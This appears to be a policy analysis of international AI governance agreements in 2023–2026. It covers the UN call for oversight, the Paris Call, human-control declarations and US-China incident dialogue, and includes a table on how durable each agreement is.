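On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The framework would need support from the US president, who had rejected global regulation four days before Guterres made the request.

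Smaller groups can agree faster, but they leave out the countries that matter most. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Three of the most important American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed without their government.

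Similarly, 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration on human control of AI in September without the United States or China. Yet Xi regularly calls for human control, and Bessent wants human judgement "firmly in command". The two governments seem to object to other countries writing the principle down for them, rather than to the principle itself.

### Which agreements have lasted

The table sorts the main agreements by how much common value each needs, and adds the Council of Europe's convention for comparison.

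| Agreement | Common value it needs | Binding | Can others check it? | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Almost none | No | Yes, meetings are easy to see | Lapsed in 2025 |
| Incident channel, 2026 | A wish to avoid accidents and misunderstandings | No | Only when somebody uses it | Not yet tested |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | A refusal to let AI start a nuclear war | No | No | Not withdrawn |
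| Human involvement in major military action, 2026 | A wish to keep command of the armed forces | No | No | Not yet tested |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Concern about catastrophic harm | No | Hardly | Later summits put less weight on safety |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Concern about harm and some openness to outsiders | No | Partly, through outside tests | Not yet tested |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, once in force | Partly, through members' reports | US has signed but not ratified |

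The Geneva talks lapsed within a year, while the understanding on nuclear weapons still stands, even though it depends slightly more on shared values. So agreements that depend less on shared values do not necessarily last longer. One difference is that talks take continuing work by officials, whereas a government can keep a promise about nuclear weapons by doing what it would have done anyway. This fits the argument by Downs and his co-authors that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little change in their behavior.

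The test is also weak because it has happened only once. The US changed administrations in January 2025, while Xi has led China throughout. No agreement in the table both binds the US and China and lets each check on the other, so nobody knows how long such an agreement would last. The texts that both countries accept call for talks, warnings and human control. Neither country has agreed to slow AI development or to let the other inspect its models.

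Older channels between the two countries suggest how the new one might last. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which naval and air officers discuss how to avoid collisions at sea. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful. The maritime talks have continued under five American presidents, although China cancelled them in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024.

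For now, the AI dialogue depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge ...", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.
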